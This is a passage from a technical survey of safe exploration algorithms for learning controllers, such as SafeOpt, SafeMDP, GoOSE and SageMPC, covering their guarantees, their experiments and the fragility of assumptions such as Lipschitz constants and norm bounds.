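Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three simulated systems with states and actions on a grid. The double integrator is a point whose speed the agent controls, and it must stay within bounds on position and speed. The pendulum must stay within bounds on angle and angular velocity. The unicycle moves at constant speed and must steer around a rectangular obstacle. For the double integrator and the pendulum, the default prior includes the exact dynamics in a small area around the rest state, and this area serves as the safe seed. The unicycle starts with a zone on the far side of the obstacle, where it is heading away.

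| System | Setting | Iterations | Share of the truly feasible zone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double integrator | Default, L = 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator | L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator | Exact dynamics known only at the rest state | 1 | 0.04% |
| Pendulum | Default, L = 3 | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum | L = 4 | 1 | 8.55% |
| Pendulum | Prior sets with radius 4 instead of 3 | 6 | 10.10% |
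| Pendulum | Exact dynamics known in a larger area | 7 | 62.71% |
| Unicycle | L = 3 | 10 | 95.78% |

They report no constraint violations, as the theory predicts when the prior model contains the true dynamics. They ensured this by centring each set of possible next states on the true next state. The shares in the last column are more informative because the theory does not predict them.

Small changes in the assumptions can determine whether the agent succeeds completely or hardly at all. For the double integrator, the true Lipschitz constant is √3, or about 1.73. Overestimating it by 10% adds two iterations, while overestimating it by 15% leaves the agent with about 1% of the zone. The coarse grid probably explains part of this jump. For a pair one grid step from a measured one, the Lipschitz bound permits 9 next states at L = 1.9 and 13 at L = 2, as many as the prior model already allowed.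 On a grid, the agent has to certify a whole step or stop, whereas in the one-dimensional example it could always advance by a smaller distance, so a larger L only slowed it down.

The pendulum result is harder to interpret. SEE may have found only half of the zone because the equilibrium is that small, or because the approximate update kept next states that the exact update would have deleted. Yang and colleagues give both explanations but do not establish which applies.

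### The assumptions

An agent that uses too small an L may rule out the true next state and then certify something dangerous. Too large an L can stop exploration early, as can too large a norm bound with Gaussian processes, according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with an overestimate of L and lowering it until the algorithm finds a reasonable solution, but never below the true value. But the agent doesn't know the true value, and an engineer who lowers L until the zone grows is choosing a safety assumption for convenience. Data can show that L is too small, but not that it is large enough.

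They also describe a statistical estimate, which takes the steepest slope between data points in many random samples and extrapolates to the largest slope possible. If the data come only from the safe seed, the estimate can miss steeper dynamics elsewhere. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests getting a Lipschitz constant from physical knowledge or accurate simulations, which can cover states the agent has not visited.

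The dynamics also have to be deterministic. With noise, a single measurement no longer reveals the true next state. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* shows the effect in a related problem, where the agent knows the dynamics but not which states are safe. The agent estimates a state's safety by averaging noisy measurements within a distance λ. More measurements reduce the error from the noise, but an error of up to Lλ remains because the measurements come from slightly different states. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent whose movements are random, as when a rover skids on sand, though the agent knows their probabilities. The agent may enter a state only if it is guaranteed to get there and return to its initial safe set without leaving the states it considers safe, so even an unlikely skid can rule a state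 out.

Yang and colleagues let the agent start each episode in any state it likes, so it can collect data on every pair in its zone, but a real robot has to drive to each state. The definition of a feasible zone ensures that the robot can stay in the zone forever, but not that it can get from one part to another. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) reports a simulation of a rover on Martian terrain, with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. Without a returnability requirement, the algorithm soon reached a state from which no safe path led to its next target, and it did not explore the area. With the requirement, it explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. When an agent can't choose its starting state, how much it can explore depends on where it can travel as well as on what it can infer.

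### Safe regions with a gap between them

The truly safe states may form separate regions. Yang and colleagues' theorem allows the new pairs to lie apart from the old zone, but they expect exploration to cross the zone's boundary and end within the region where it began. A system that moves continuously cannot pass from one safe region to another without becoming unsafe on the way, so even an agent that knew the dynamics perfectly could safely explore another region only by starting there.

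The gap also matters when no physical movement is involved. Suppose an engineer tunes the settings of a controller and each trial is a fresh experiment. Nothing prevents a trial in the second region except that the algorithm has not certified it. Let q(a) be the unknown safety value of the setting a, which is safe if q(a) ≥ 0, and let L be a valid Lipschitz constant for q. Even if the agent knows q(a) exactly, it can certify another setting b only if

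q(a) − L · |a − b| ≥ 0

Now let a be in the first region and b in the second. The straight line between them passes through some unsafe setting p, because otherwise the regions would be connected. Since q falls from q(a) to below zero between a and p, q(a) is less than L · |a − p|. The point b is farther from a than p is, so q(a) is also less than L · |a − b|, and the condition fails. This holds for every a in the first region, so more measurements there do not help. Advancing in small steps does not help either, because the first step across the gap must start from a setting in the first region.

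*Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) derives a limit on how far from its data an agent using a Gaussian process can certify points as safe. Far from the data, the prediction returns to the prior mean and the uncertainty to its prior size. If the mean and the safety threshold are both zero, the estimated probability that a distant point is safe is about 50%, but the paper's safety rule requires about 97.7%. In the paper's example, with ten measurements and a kernel length scale of about 0.126, the agent cannot certify anything more than 0.563 from its data, and the second safe region is over 0.7 away. With 100 measurements and the same kernel, the formula gives a limit of about 0.72. But this is a worst-case bound, and in the paper's test, further measurements in the first region left the certified region almost unchanged.

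*BOATS* (2024), a study of controlling thermoacoustic systems, includes a demonstration of SafeOpt, an algorithm that tries only settings it has certified as safe. The safe settings lie between 0.5 and 9 and between 12.5 and 15, and the best is 14. Starting in the lower range, SafeOpt finds the best setting there but never reaches 14. It could have found 14 if the safe seed had included nearby settings.

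Li and colleagues supply the missing information from a related system, such as a simulator, by modelling both systems jointly. In their example, this certifies the second region, provided the model correctly captures how the two systems are related. *GoSafe* (2021) instead searches globally for new settings, starting each trial from a state where a backup policy can keep the system safe.

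## Growing the certified region from its edge

If neighbouring points have similar safety values, an agent can enlarge its certified region by measuring near the edge until the margin there is small enough to certify points just beyond it. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, and many later schemes build on SafeOpt.

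### SafeOpt

SafeOpt tunes the settings of a system that starts afresh in every trial, so the agent does not have to travel from one setting to the next. As before, q(a) is the unknown safety value of setting a, and a is safe if q(a) ≥ 0. In the original version q is also the quantity to maximise, so a setting counts as unsafe if it performs too badly. The number of settings is finite, and a Gaussian process gives each one a lower bound l(a) and an upper bound u(a). SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds it has found so far, so the interval between them never widens. Each round has four steps:

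1. Certify every setting b for which some already certified setting a satisfies l(a) − L · |a − b| ≥ 0.
2. List the expanders. A certified setting a is an expander if u(a) − L · |a − b| ≥ 0 for some uncertified b, which means that the best value still possible at a would certify something new.
3. List the possible optima, which are the certified settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
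4. Measure the setting with the widest interval on either list, and refit the model.

Suppose L is 1, the settings are 0.1 apart, and the interval for q at a = 0 runs from 0.2 to 0.7. The lower end certifies settings up to 0.2 away. If q were 0.7, it would certify settings up to 0.7 away, so a is an expander and worth measuring. After some measurements, the interval runs from 0.43 to 0.47. Now a certifies settings up to 0.4 away, and it could not certify the one at 0.5 even if q were 0.47. It is no longer an expander, so SafeOpt measures elsewhere unless a may be the optimum. SafeOpt thus uses the lower end of the interval to decide which settings it may try and the upper end to decide which of them are worth trying.

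Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always measures the certified setting with the highest upper bound. They used 100 random functions on a grid of 2,500 settings, with 100 seeds per function and 100 measurements per run. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value on average. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it did not measure settings just above the safety threshold, which had low values but were the only ones through which the region could grow. SafeOpt's advantage was smaller on data from rats with spinal cord injuries, where both rules safely explored a large part of the reachable electrode configurations.

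### What SafeOpt guarantees

No algorithm can learn q exactly from noisy measurements, so the guarantee allows a tolerance ε. Suppose an algorithm knows q to within ε on a set S. With only the Lipschitz constant to go on, it can add every setting b for which some a in S satisfies

q(a) − ε − L · |a − b| ≥ 0

Repeating this step from the safe seed until nothing changes gives the ε-reachable set. SafeOpt tries only safe settings and finds one whose value is within ε of the best in this set, with probability at least 1 − δ for both together. It needs at most t measurements, where t is the smallest number that satisfies

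t/(β²γ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε²

N is the number of settings that SafeOpt could reach with perfect measurements, and C is 8/ln(1 + 1/s²). While the certified set stays the same, the information gain limits SafeOpt to finding an interval wider than ε on its lists roughly Cβ²γ/ε² times. After that, either the set grows by at least one setting or SafeOpt has already certified everything in the ε-reachable set. The set can grow at most N times, which gives the factor N + 1.

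The bound is far too loose to predict how long exploration will take. With N = 1,000, ε = 0.1, a noise variance of 0.01, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ fixed at 10, although it really grows with t, the bound is about 4 million measurements using the confidence factor of Chowdhury and Gopalan, and over 200 trillion using the older factor in the original proof. In the experiments, SafeOpt made good progress with 100 measurements.

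The guarantee does not rule out an exploration deadlock, because it defines the reachable set by the same rule that SafeOpt uses. Suppose the only way to a better area leads through settings with q = 0.1, which are all safe, and let L = 2. On a grid with spacing 0.05, SafeOpt needs q(a) − ε ≥ 0.1 to certify the next setting, so it stops there for any positive ε. With a spacing of 0.02, it can continue if ε is at most 0.06. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) likewise notes that a finer grid improves exploration. A finer grid also increases N and requires more computation.

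### StageOpt: expansion first

Safety and performance are often separate quantities, such as the temperature of a gripper and the force it exerts. SafeOpt must then compare the widths of intervals in different units, and the choice of units affects whether it expands or optimises. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduces StageOpt, which avoids this comparison by expanding first and optimising second. The first stage measures only expanders, and ends once every expander's interval is narrower than ε or after a fixed number of measurements. The second stage can use any standard optimiser within the certified set. The bound for the first stage has the same form as SafeOpt's.

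In simulations with safety functions a tenth the size of the performance function, StageOpt enlarged the certified set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good settings sooner. Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to choose electrode patterns for stimulating the spinal cord of a patient with tetraplegia, in 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. StageOpt tried no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns did better than the physicians' best choice. The physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. These results are encouraging for safety but are weak evidence about the therapy, because there was only one patient and the model assumes that the patient's response does not change over time. Any recovery during those ten weeks would therefore look like an effect of the stimulation.

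### When the agent has to travel

A rover cannot jump to the state it wants to measure. SafeMDP, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extends SafeOpt to this case. The agent knows where each action leads, and actions have no random effects, but it does not know which states are safe. It may add a state to its certified region only if the state passes three tests:

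- The Lipschitz bound shows that the state is safe.
- The agent can reach it in one step from the current region.
- From there it can return to the current region through states that are also certified as safe.

The agent then picks the expander with the widest interval, takes the shortest safe path there and measures. The returnability test ensures that such a path always exists, provided that the agent can get from any seed state to any other. The paper proves that the agent certifies everything it could safely reach at tolerance ε, and it bounds the number of measurements needed in the same form as SafeOpt's bound. This bound doesn't include travel between measurements, which may be long.

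The Mars simulation used a real height map of 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre cells. The rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety threshold was set at a cautious 25 degrees, or a rise of about 0.47 metres per cell. SafeMDP reached over 80% coverage in 525 iterations. A version that measured the most uncertain certified step, whether or not it was an expander, was also safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same time. Measuring only expanders made much more difference here than in the rat data.

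The proof does not cover this experiment, because the agent used β = 2 throughout and certified states directly from the confidence intervals, without the Lipschitz constant. The researchers also had to tune the kernel to make the rover both safe and willing to explore. A team exploring an unknown landscape could not tune it by trial and error.

### When the dynamics are unknown

SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows where its actions lead. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* drops this assumption and grows a region of attraction instead. It uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the policy lowers V from every state with V ≤ c except the target, an agent that starts in this level set stays there and converges to the target. The certified region is the largest level set for which the agent can show this.

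The predicted V of the next state can be wrong by at most the Lipschitz constant of V times βσ. This is an uncertainty margin of the same form as in the barrier condition. Since a computer cannot check infinitely many states, the algorithm checks a grid and requires

predicted V(next state) + margin < V(x) − Kτ

where τ is the largest distance from a state to its grid point and K combines the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. If K is 7 and τ is 0.01, every step has to lower V by at least 0.07 even when the agent knows the dynamics perfectly. More data do not reduce this second margin, but a finer grid does.

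To learn, the agent looks for state-action pairs whose next state certainly lies in the level set, and measures the one with the widest interval. The action may raise V for a moment, because the current policy can bring the agent back from any state in the set. This gives the agent more freedom than if each exploratory action had to satisfy the decrease condition itself. After each measurement it refits the model, adapts the policy and computes the largest c again. (Researchers have enlarged barrier certificates for a quadrotor in a similar way.)

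The paper proves that, after finitely many measurements, the agent can safely explore at least as much as an agent that started from the same seed and knew V of the next state to within ε throughout its safe set. Like the analysis of Yang and colleagues, the proof assumes that the agent can measure at any state in its region, which may require resets on a real machine. The level set must also grow in all directions at once. If the decrease condition fails at a single state with V = 2, c stays below 2, however safe the other states are. A different Lyapunov function might avoid that state, but the analysis takes V as given.

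The experiment used a simulated pendulum with limited torque, which falls over if it leans too far. The initial model underestimated the mass and left out friction, so the first policy was safe only in a small region. After 50 data points, the certified region was much larger and still lay within the true safe region, the policy performed far better, and the pendulum had never fallen. For this version, the researchers again used β = 2 and gave up the exploration guarantee to make the policy update practical. The certified region can therefore grow quickly when there are two state variables and the initial model is reasonable.

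### When the dynamics are random

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, study systems with continuous random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulent air. The learner starts without a model of the dynamics. It certifies controls, which are whole plans described by a few parameters, rather than states. It runs a control many times and uses the trajectories to estimate how likely the system is to be in a safe state at each moment, and how likely it is to end where the learner can reset it. Kernel regression extends both estimates to controls the learner has not tried.

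A control is certified if the lower confidence bounds on its safety and reset probabilities are both high enough. The learner tries the certified control and time with the greatest uncertainty, and stops when this uncertainty falls below a tolerance η. It needs smooth probability densities, bounds on the RKHS norms of the safety and reset functions, one control known to be safe, and one known to permit a reset.

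The main theorem guarantees safety with high probability, and accurate estimates for all certified controls. For sufficiently smooth systems, the number of iterations grows at most like 1/η³, and the number of trajectories needed per control grows at most like the cube of the number of iterations, up to logarithmic factors. Halving η may take 8 times as many iterations and 512 times as many trajectories per control.

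The theorem has two weaknesses. It limits the probability of being in an unsafe state at each moment, so the probability of being unsafe at some point during a run can be higher. It also does not establish how large the final certified set will be, which Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave to future work. A learner that learns its initial set very well and never leaves it would satisfy the theorem, so unlike SafeOpt's guarantee, this one does not rule out an early deadlock.

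An experiment by Brogat-Motte and colleagues suggests that the gap matters. A simulated vehicle moved in a square, with strong random disturbances in one part of it, and had to end each run near the centre. Two steering directions determined the control. After 1,000 learning iterations, they compared the predicted safety probabilities with the true ones for 1,000 random controls. When they limited the failure probability to 0.1, the mean squared error was 0.70. It fell to 0.52 with a limit of 0.3, 0.37 with 0.5, and 0.002 with no limit.

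An error of 0.70 is very large for a probability, since always guessing one half would give at most 0.25. The regression falls back to zero far from its data, so the learner most likely predicted danger for many fairly safe controls that it never tried. Brogat-Motte and colleagues explain that controls with probabilities close to the limit act as bottlenecks, which slow exploration and may stop it. The stretch of barely safe settings in SafeOpt is the same obstacle.

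### Measuring where it does not matter

Measuring at an expander can enlarge the certified region, but the new part may be irrelevant to the task. SafeMDP sends the rover to the most uncertain expander even if the scientists are interested in a rock at the other end of the map. StageOpt does all its expansion before it starts to optimise, and in their simulations Sui and colleagues allowed up to 80 of the 100 measurements for expansion.

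The Lyapunov method has the same problem with actions. Measuring an action very different from the current policy's rarely enlarges the level set, because the policy changes only a little at each update. The practical version therefore explores only actions close to the policy's. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) narrows exploration further by expanding the region only towards points that a separate optimiser proposes.

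### Wrong constants

Like the method of Yang and colleagues, SafeOpt can certify unsafe settings if L is too small and can stop expanding the certified region if L is too large. If q = 0.5 at some setting and L = 10, SafeOpt certifies only settings within a distance of 0.05, so on a grid with spacing 0.1 it never expands to a neighboring setting.

The confidence factor can do similar damage. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports that implementations of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theoretical β with a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, which invalidates the guarantee. The paper tests the effect of this replacement, along with a version that uses a valid β, on 100 random functions of one variable, each with a true RKHS norm of 10. The valid β is based on the information in the data collected instead of the maximum γ. Each algorithm ran 10,000 times per function, with 20 measurements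 per run. Performance is the value of the setting the algorithm selects as best, as a percentage of the maximum, with both measured from the safety threshold.

| Algorithm | Runs that did not get started | Runs with a safety violation | Violations for the worst function | Final performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
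| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

Even with the correct norm bound, almost a third of the runs did not start within 20 measurements, and doubling the bound raised this to over two thirds. Some might have started later, but a long delay is nearly as bad as a deadlock when each trial wears out a machine.

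LoSBO, the paper's own algorithm, takes β out of the safety test. If it measures y at a, it certifies b when

y − E − L · |a − b| ≥ 0

where E is an upper bound on the noise. The Gaussian process now only decides where to measure, so the engineer can tune β freely without risking safety. The safety guarantee is even certain instead of probable, as long as L and E are valid. In exchange LoSBO loses SafeOpt's exploration guarantee. The researchers suspect that it can fail to explore in unusual cases, though they never saw one.

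For this comparison, the researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which nobody can do in practice. SafeOpt received the same L, so the test shows that LoSBO makes better use of it, but not that engineers can find it. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* considers a Lipschitz constant more intuitive to estimate from data than a norm. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* rejects such estimates where every violation is unacceptable, because the measurements used to make them would already have to be safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, calls finding an upper bound "not trivial", although engineers have applied the approach to a car's steering controller.

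Other methods remove L instead. One version of SafeOpt certifies any setting whose own lower bound is above the threshold. It became popular in robotics after *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) used it to tune a flight controller. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) also certifies settings from their lower bounds and proves that each iteration is safe. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) criticizes an earlier method of this type for giving up its exploration guarantee, and keeps the guarantee by deriving the continuity it needs from the norm bound B. The engineer then has one fewer constant to supply, but B is harder to interpret than L.

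For a moving system, a Lipschitz constant is a weak substitute for a norm bound because errors can multiply at every step. With a constant of 1.5 per step, a small error can grow more than 3,000-fold in 20 steps. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the amount of data needed may then grow exponentially with the length of the plan, and it assumes a known norm bound.

### The cost of more dimensions

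SafeOpt finds the expanders by comparing certified settings with uncertified ones, which requires a finite list of settings. With 100 values per parameter, two parameters give 10,000 combinations and five give 10 billion. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, such grids become impractical above about three dimensions. The Lyapunov method has the same problem with its grid of states, but it can do the calculation between trials while it keeps using the last certified policy.

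One option is to do without expanders. In LoS-GP-UCB, a variant of LoSBO, each measurement certifies a ball around the measured setting. The algorithm searches each ball for the highest upper bound with ordinary gradient methods, which need no grid. It remained safe and performed well in tests. But its rule is almost the same as the one that got stuck in the original SafeOpt experiments because it skipped unpromising settings at the edge. The paper argues that this is rarely serious in practice, and engineers can raise β to encourage exploration. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* keeps exploration as the aim and chooses the safe parameters whose measurement is most informative according to the Gaussian process itself, so it needs neither a grid nor a separate Lipschitz constant.

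Avoiding the grid saves computation, but the number of measurements can still grow rapidly with dimension. Suppose each measurement certifies everything within a distance of 0.1, and the whole unit cube is safe. Comparing volumes shows that certifying all of it takes at least 32 measurements in two dimensions, 239 in three and about 19,000 in five. An agent that relies on these local certificates can take far fewer measurements only by leaving most of the safe region uncertified.

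## Optimistic plans within pessimistic safety limits

An agent that certifies only part of the safe region has to decide which part. SafeOpt and its relatives measure wherever the edge of the certified region is uncertain, regardless of what lies beyond it. Other methods choose measurements based on the task. The agent plans as if the best plausible model were true and measures whatever stops it from carrying out that plan, but it only takes actions that are safe under the worst plausible model.

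Suppose a robot has to reach a goal behind a long wall with one door, and does not know where the wall or the door is. If it always drives to the certified position nearest the goal, it ends up measuring in front of the wall and stays there, because no other certified position is nearer. If it plans optimistically, it assumes that it can drive straight through, finds out by measuring that it cannot, and tries the next stretch of wall. Each failure rules out a stretch, so the robot eventually finds the door or learns that it cannot safely reach one. Acting on an optimistic assumption gives the robot the data to correct it, which it would not collect if it wrongly assumed that the way was blocked.

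### Expansion that serves a goal

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* introduces GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), an add-on for any algorithm that decides what to try next without considering safety. The paper calls that algorithm the oracle. GoOSE keeps two sets of settings. The pessimistic set grows by SafeOpt's rule, l(a) − L · |a − b| ≥ 0. The optimistic set uses the upper bound u instead of the lower bound l, less a tolerance: u(a) − L · |a − b| − ε ≥ 0. For an agent that has to travel, both sets also require a path there and back. The algorithm works as follows:

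1. The oracle proposes a setting from the optimistic set.
2. If the proposal is also in the pessimistic set, the agent tries it and the oracle learns from the result.
3. Otherwise GoOSE ranks the uncertified settings by how much they would help to reach the proposal, for example by the length of the shortest path from each to the proposal through the optimistic set.
4. It takes the highest-ranked settings that a measurement inside the pessimistic set could certify at once, and makes the most uncertain of the measurements that could do so.
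5. It updates both sets and returns to step 3, until the proposal has either entered the pessimistic set or dropped out of the optimistic one. If it has dropped out, the oracle proposes something else.

If every setting has the same rank, GoOSE chooses measurements by the same rule as SafeMDP. The paper proves that GoOSE visits only safe settings with probability at least 1 − δ, and that its number of safety measurements has a bound of the same form as SafeOpt's, whatever the ranking. GoOSE can stop early, but in the worst case it saves no measurements, because an oracle whose proposals all fail makes it explore everything. The paper also proves that a deterministic oracle eventually makes the same choices as if it had started with a suitable safe set.

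In tests on random functions, with a standard optimiser as the oracle, GoOSE converged faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The difference was larger in two dimensions than in one, since a two-dimensional region has a longer edge and more of it is irrelevant to finding the optimum. On 64 simulated rover journeys across real Martian terrain, GoOSE found a first safe path with 30% of the measurements that SafeMDP needed and 13% of its exploration cost. SEO, a goal-directed method that is not guaranteed to find a path even when one exists, needed 38% of the measurements but less than 1% of the cost. SEO minimises the cost of the trajectory, whereas this version of GoOSE aimed to reduce measurements. For a rover that spends most of its energy on driving, SEO's result may matter more, although the paper notes that GoOSE's ranking can be changed to account for travel.

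These journeys also began with substantial prior knowledge, because the researchers had fitted the kernel for each site to 1,000 measurements at random locations. They suggest that satellite images could provide such measurements. They also fixed β at 3 and did not use the Lipschitz constant, so the theorem does not cover the results.

### Whole policies under unknown dynamics

GoOSE knows where each action leads and is uncertain only about safety. In ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, the dynamics themselves are unknown, and the agent certifies whole policies. A policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode is at most d under the worst model in the calibrated set. In the first stage, the agent chooses a certified policy π and a plausible model f together, so as to maximise

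E[sum of ‖σ(x,π(x))‖ over the states x of the episode]

The agent chooses the model f optimistically. Among all the dynamics that the data allow, it plans with those that would take it through the most uncertain states. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to the second stage and maximises reward within the certified set.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost of at most d. They also prove that after n episodes its reward is within ε of the best policy it could have certified in H rounds of expansion if it had known the dynamics to precision ε. Here n is the smallest number for which

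n/(γβ⁴) ≥ constant · (H + 1)T⁶/ε²

and T is the length of an episode. Doubling T multiplies the right-hand side by 64, so the theorem shows that exploration ends, but says little about when.

The safety guarantee is also weaker than that of a barrier condition. Like the cost limit for the pen-turning hand, it applies to an average, so it permits occasional failures. The limit excludes them almost surely only when d = 0.

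In tests with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a cart-pole, ActSafe incurred no safety cost over ten episodes of exploration. An unconstrained exploration algorithm and a version of ActSafe that relied on the mean prediction both incurred costs. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either, which As and colleagues attribute to its pessimism.

For simulated robots that navigate by camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and used the networks' disagreement as σ. Predictions from randomly initialised networks cannot be used to certify safety, so the researchers first gave the agent 200,000 steps, less than 5% of all the data, in which unsafe behaviour had no consequences. Afterwards, ActSafe violated the constraints far less than the baselines did but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. Engineers could use this method only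 where such a warm-up is possible, in a simulator or under supervision.

They also tested ActSafe on three navigation tasks that give a reward only at the goal. ActSafe violated the constraint once and did much better than a greedy agent that collected data only in pursuit of reward. This supports the bonus for uncertainty, but it is only indirect evidence about deadlock, because a greedy agent has trouble with rare rewards even when everything is safe. The experiment does not separate that trouble from a failure to enlarge the certified set.

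The engineer must choose the length of ActSafe's first stage in advance. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (2020) avoids this choice with SEELS (sequential exploration and exploitation for learning safely). SEELS first looks for a safe trajectory to the goal under its current model, trying a range of durations. If it finds one, it executes that trajectory. Otherwise, it plans a trajectory to collect information and then tries again. The paper acknowledges that this split is worse than optimising both aims together but does not quantify the difference. A more serious objection, from Prajapat and colleagues, is that the analysis assumes the task becomes feasible at some point and does not guarantee that exploring reduces the uncertainty. An agent in an exploration deadlock could therefore alternate forever between searching for a path to the goal and exploring.

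### Known dynamics and unknown obstacles

A guarantee against this outcome came first for the easier case in which the agent knows its dynamics but not where it is safe. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, study a vehicle that moves continuously and measures a safety value q, such as its clearance from obstacles, with some noise. The pessimistic set contains the states with l ≥ 0, and the optimistic set those with u − ε ≥ 0. The vehicle may go to a state only if it can get there and back to a known safe set within a time T, without leaving the pessimistic set. Among these states it picks any with

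u − l ≥ ε

drives there, measures and returns. When no such state is left, it stops.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that the vehicle has then learned everything it could learn safely at this tolerance. Suppose it could reach some further state through the optimistic set but not through the pessimistic one. The path to that state must leave the pessimistic set at some point, where l = 0. That point is also in the optimistic set, so u is at least ε there. The interval is therefore at least ε wide at a point the vehicle could have visited, so the vehicle would not have stopped.

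Prajapat and colleagues improve the bound greatly with a proof that does not use a grid. They count all measurements together, so SafeOpt's factor N + 1 disappears. Each measurement has an interval at least ε wide, and the squares of all the widths add up to at most Cβ²γ, so there can be at most Cβ²γ/ε² measurements. With the same numbers and confidence factor, this bound is about 4,000 measurements, compared with about 4 million for SafeOpt. A corridor in which q is only 0.1 could stop SafeOpt on a coarse grid, but it does not stop this agent if ε is less than 0.1.

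The theorem applies only if the vehicle's dynamics let it approach the edge of the pessimistic set and turn back. Prajapat and colleagues give the counterexample of a pendulum that can only rotate anticlockwise and is unable to avoid a collision once it is close enough to detect an obstacle. Cars, wheeled robots and drones usually satisfy the condition.

The algorithm SageMPC (safe guaranteed exploration using model predictive control) adds a goal to exploration. The vehicle computes the best resting place in the optimistic set and the best in the pessimistic set. If the pessimistic one is at least as good, the vehicle drives there and has finished. Otherwise it takes an informative measurement close to the optimistic one and compares again. SageMPC uses the two sets in the same way as GoOSE, but in continuous space. It also replans as soon as it has new data.

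### Why every optimistic plan yields data

SageMPC and GoOSE assume that the agent can go exactly where it chooses to measure, which an agent with unknown dynamics cannot do. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat and colleagues drop this assumption. Their agent knows which states and inputs are permitted but must learn the dynamics from a single run without resets. From state x with input u, the next state is f(x,u), where f is unknown, plus a disturbance of size at most η.

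At each point the agent considers policies for the next H steps. They define three sets of them:

- The pessimistic set contains the policies that respect all constraints and end in the known safe set under every model in the calibrated set.
- The true set contains the policies that do so under the actual dynamics.
- The optimistic set contains the policies that do so under at least one model in the calibrated set.

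In every case the policy has to cope with all possible disturbances. If the calibrated set contains the true dynamics, every pessimistic policy is truly safe, and every truly safe policy is in the optimistic set. The agent executes only pessimistic policies and aims to enlarge the pessimistic set until it covers all truly safe policies that stay at least ε away from every limit.

Let w(x,u) be the width of the confidence interval for the next state, which is 2βσ for the most uncertain component. The sampling rule is to find a pessimistic policy that, under at least one plausible model, passes through a state and input with

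w(x,u) ≥ ε_d

Suppose a drone has no data from the air beside a building, and under one plausible model a certified plan takes it there in two seconds. Flying the plan yields information whether or not the drone arrives. If it does, it takes measurements beside the building. If it ends up a metre away, the model was wrong somewhere along the route, and the drone has taken measurements along that route.

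For this to be a proof, the deviation has to be larger than small errors could explain, since small errors can grow along the way. Let ε_c be the width above which a measurement counts as informative, L the Lipschitz constant of the system under its policy, and L_w that of w. Suppose w were below ε_c all along the true trajectory. Then the gap between the planned and the true trajectory would grow at each step to at most (L + L_w) times its previous size plus ε_c + η. After at most H steps it would be smaller than S(ε_c + η), where S is the sum of (L + L_w)^k for k from 0 to H − 1. Prajapat and colleagues therefore set

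ε_d = ε_c + L_w · S · (ε_c + η)

If the planned trajectory has w ≥ ε_d at some step, the true trajectory is close enough to it at that step that w ≥ ε_c there. This contradicts the supposition, so every plan that satisfies the rule yields at least one informative measurement.

The rest follows the usual information argument. The agent finds no further plan of this kind after at most n iterations, where n is the largest number with

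n/(β²γ) ≤ 8H/(ε_c² · ln(1 + H/s²))

and each iteration lasts at most H steps. At that point all plausible models make nearly the same predictions along every pessimistic policy. Now take an optimistic policy just outside the pessimistic set. It is safe with some room to spare under one model, and the other models predict almost the same trajectory, so it is safe under all of them and belongs to the pessimistic set after all. The theorem thus rules out an exploration deadlock up to the tolerance ε, for all policies connected to those the agent can already certify.

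### Learning only what the reward requires

Learning the dynamics everywhere is wasteful if the agent only has to fly one route. SageDynX, the second algorithm in the paper, makes learning depend on the reward:

1. Compute the highest reward over H steps that any optimistic policy could achieve under any plausible model.
2. Compute the highest reward that a pessimistic policy is sure to achieve. For this, take its reward under the mean model and subtract a penalty for the uncertainty along its trajectory.
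3. If the second value is within a tolerance Kε of the first, return to the safe set and adopt the pessimistic policy.
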